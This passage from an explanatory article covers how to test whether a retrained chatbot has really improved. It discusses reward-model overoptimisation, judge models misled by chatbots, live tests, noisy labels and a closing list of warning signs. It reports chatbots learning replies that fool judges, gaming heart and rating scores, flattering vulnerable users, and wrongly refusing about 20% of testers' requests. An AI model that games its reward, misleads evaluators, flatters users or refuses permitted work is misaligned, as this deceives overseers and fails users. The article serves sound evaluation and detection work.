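$$ga+(1-g)f.$$

In the earlier worked example, $g=0.83$, $a=0.88$ and $f=0.12$, so the reward model marks 75% of replies as good. Suppose retraining raises this figure to 85%. The true share of good replies may have risen to 96%, or it may still be 83%, with the chatbot now making the kinds of mistake that the reward model misses 70% of the time.

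Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on grade-school maths problems, where the right answers are known. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing step-by-step reasoning. When the model could reason, it started at 84% correct on similar problems, and the gap between accepted and correct answers after training was 9 percentage points. The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so a circular test can mislead most where the chatbot is least accurate.

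### How Meta tested BlenderBot 3x

The reward model for BlenderBot 3x both labelled the training data and scored the results, so its score alone couldn't show that the chatbot had improved. Xu and colleagues also measured F1 overlap with human-written replies, which doesn't depend on the reward model. The two measures generally rose together, but training on raw ratings raised the reward model's score and lowered the overlap.

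Xu and colleagues used human judges to evaluate the full 175-billion-parameter chatbot. They randomly sampled 213 deployment conversations with safe contexts that they had not used to train the reward model, and had each version of the chatbot write new replies. Three crowdworkers judged each reply, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They also put the final version on the public website and collected ordinary users' ratings.

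| Verdict on a reply | Crowdworkers, before | Crowdworkers, after | Users, before | Users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, or thumbs-up | 85.3% | 94.4% | 2.12% | 3.47% |
| Bad, or thumbs-down | 14.7% | 5.6% | 1.63% | 1.40% |
| Off topic | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.67% | 0.30% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 2.5% | 0.38% | 0.52% |
| Repetitive | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.26% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.07% |

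The crowdworkers' verdict is fairly convincing, since the margin of error on the 9-point improvement would be less than 6 points even if they judged only one reply per conversation. However, crowdworkers had also supplied many of the reward model's training labels through the same kind of task, so their verdict can reveal the reward model's mistakes but not any difference between their tastes and users'.

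The users' ratings help with that, although they came from only 957 conversations. If these were as long as earlier conversations and were split equally between the two versions, each version wrote roughly 5,500 replies, and the new one got about 75 more thumbs-ups and 13 fewer thumbs-downs. The increase in thumbs-ups is probably real, but the drop in thumbs-downs could easily be chance, as could the small increases in complaints about nonsense and repetition.

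The crowdworkers saw only safe contexts, so their evaluation doesn't show how the chatbot handled hostile users. In automatic tests, the same kind of training had not improved the smaller model's safety in the most adversarial conversations.

### A second reward model

A reward model trained on other data can reveal overfitting before any user sees the new chatbot. Nie and colleagues had one reward model trained on real user traffic and another trained on internal testers' conversations. They gave the old and new versions of a chatbot the same prompts and measured how often each reward model preferred the new version's reply. A win rate of 50% means no change, and successful versions typically had win rates of 50% to 65%.

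Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons according to the user-traffic model but only 43.7% according to the internal one. In a week-long live test, engagement depth, the average amount of use among people who used the chatbots, fell by 2.9% compared with the previous version. Engagement breadth, how regularly people used them, rose by only 0.05%. Version 11 had raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.5%.

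Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted the user-traffic model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, treat anything above 65% as a danger sign, and look for large disagreements between the two models. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement started rising again. Other developers would need to find their own limits, because these are based mainly on one failure among eight deployed versions, and a win rate also depends on how consistently the reward model scores replies.

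Researchers have long used a separate judge to study this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score in that study rose and then fell as the chatbot drifted further from its starting point.

Newer experiments show that a separate judge can fail too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges on labels from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then used the small judges to train chatbots. When the small judges gave a score immediately, the chatbots' scores from them kept rising, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, both scores rose, but partly because the chatbots had learned to write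 replies that misled gpt-oss-120b as well. One 8-billion-parameter chatbot won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1, and ranked above much stronger models.

Zhou also found that Llama and Gemma judges accepted more of the Qwen model's wrong answers after it was trained, although neither judge was used in the training. Requiring judges from all three families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer first, it accepted only about 1%. This method suits maths problems, but many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer.

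### When a model judge prefers the worse reply

Model judges can undervalue replies improved by user feedback. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash revise replies, its revisions addressed the user's real complaint in 89% of cases when it was given the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, preferred the revision written without the complaint in 55% of comparisons and the one written with it in only 33%.

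When only one of two revisions fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time, so it wasn't simply rewarding other improvements in replies that had both fixed the problem.

In an easier test, the judge chose an original reply over a copy with one planted error at least 96% of the time. Two independent revisions differ in many more ways, so a single error is easier to overlook. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions written without feedback made more changes to style and fewer to content, and that the judge seemed to favour the stylistic changes. A chatbot's score could therefore fall after it was trained on useful corrections.

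The judge also needs to be stronger than the model it evaluates. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash recognised the correct revision in 88% of cases where it could fix the planted error itself, but in only 72% of cases where it needed feedback to do so, which are the cases where feedback adds the most.

The judge's task is easier when it is shown the complaint and asked whether the reply addresses it. On planted errors, this check agreed well with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On real complaints, kappa was only 0.24. The 34% figure is uncertain because it depends on this check. The researchers also didn't have people verify the judge's choices between revisions, because the replies were long and often technical.

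### Human comparisons and noisy labels

Before launching the character chatbots, Nie and colleagues had annotators chat with them and choose between replies from the old and new versions at every turn. The conversation then continued with one of the two replies, picked at random regardless of which one the annotator preferred, so its history didn't favour either version.

Each new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of these human comparisons with the previous one. The reward model correctly predicted that each version would improve but overestimated the gains, putting the win rates between 53.6% and 57.6%. The small improvements added up, and the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7.

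Detecting such small improvements takes many comparisons. It takes about 1,600 to get a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, and about 250,000 to get a margin of 0.2 points. A test with 200 comparisons would miss most of the gains between versions.

Disagreement between annotators also makes improvements harder to see. Suppose a test label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the model's own mistakes. A model with true accuracy $A$ will have a measured accuracy of

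$$A(1-\varepsilon)+(1-A)\varepsilon=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)A.$$

The measured gain is the real gain multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, the same factor by which random errors weaken training labels. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, a real gain of 4 points appears as 1.6 points.

This helps explain why Nie and colleagues' reward models improved far more on pairs where three annotators agreed than on one annotator's choices. The ranges below cover three ways of choosing the training labels.

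| Reward model | One random annotator | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores replies separately, before training | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Scores replies separately, after training | 58.9–60.2% | 70.6–71.0% |
| Compares replies directly, before training | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Compares replies directly, after training | 60.6–61.5% | 72.1–72.9% |

Tests that include only replies all raters agree on can't show whether a chatbot has become better or worse at handling contested requests.

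### Live tests and back-testing

A live test randomly assigns some users to the old chatbot and others to the new one, so that differences between the groups don't bias the comparison. Unlike annotators, these users have their own reasons for using the product. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic for a week.

Live tests of rare reactions need to be very large. If users put a heart on 0.1% of replies, a test needs about 1.6 million replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase in that rate. Ratings also stop being an independent check once the chatbot has been trained to get them, which was part of the problem with GPT-4o's trial. A week is usually too short to show whether advice was harmful or whether users will tire of a new style.

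Han and colleagues checked whether P[Love], their heart predictor, could forecast the results of live tests. They had ten versions of the chatbot reply to the same 10,000 user prompts and calculated each version's average score. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that the versions had produced in past live tests. Ten versions is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99.

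None of the ten versions had been trained directly on the score. This matters because a measure can track quality well among ordinary replies but stop doing so once a system is trained to produce replies that score highly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) allows for this in its definition of a good proxy, which must correlate with the true goal when the original model is acting. In its traffic example, higher average speed usually went with shorter commutes, but a system optimised for average speed did worse on the true goal than typical human drivers.

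P[Love] still predicted hearts fairly well after the chatbot was optimised for it. The average score rose by 18% for the version with a small weight on hearts and by 33% for the one with a larger weight, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both overestimates were within the live test's margin of error. The score was still a poor measure of overall quality, because helpfulness fell and the chatbot started saying unnecessary goodbyes. Han and colleagues recommend using P[Love] to block releases that would get fewer hearts, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

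### Accuracy, safety and flattery

A system's average rating can rise while it gets worse at something users seldom notice. Version 7 of Meta's character chatbots had won more human comparisons than earlier versions, but it scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On MBPP, a programming test, it scored 66.6% compared with 86.0%. These lower scores may be acceptable in a chatbot built for entertainment, but probably not in a general assistant.

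Evaluators should report safety results for hostile conversations separately, since these make up only part of the traffic and a change there may barely affect the average. The measured refusal rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Nie and colleagues found that, by version 15, the character chatbots wrongly refused about 20% of requests in internal testers' conversations, but fewer than 5% in ordinary users' conversations.

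To test for flattery, a developer can ask the same factual question several times, changing only the opinion the user expresses, and check that the answer stays the same. A few prompts should describe users who seem vulnerable or eager for approval, because Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to treat those users differently without much change in its benchmark scores.

### Warning signs

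Before releasing a retrained chatbot, developers should investigate if they see any of the following:

- The reward model's score has risen, but human verdicts or overlap with human-written replies have not.
- The new version wins far more often than successful versions did in the past. Meta's limit is 65%.
- Reward models trained on different data disagree about which version is better.
- A small chatbot outranks much larger ones on a test scored by a language model.
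- The chatbot uses far more emojis, farewells or stock phrases, or its replies have become much longer.
- Thumbs-ups have increased, but nobody has tested for flattery or factual errors.
- Results have improved on average but worsened in hostile conversations or for vulnerable users.
- Expert testers think something is wrong, even though the automatic scores look good.
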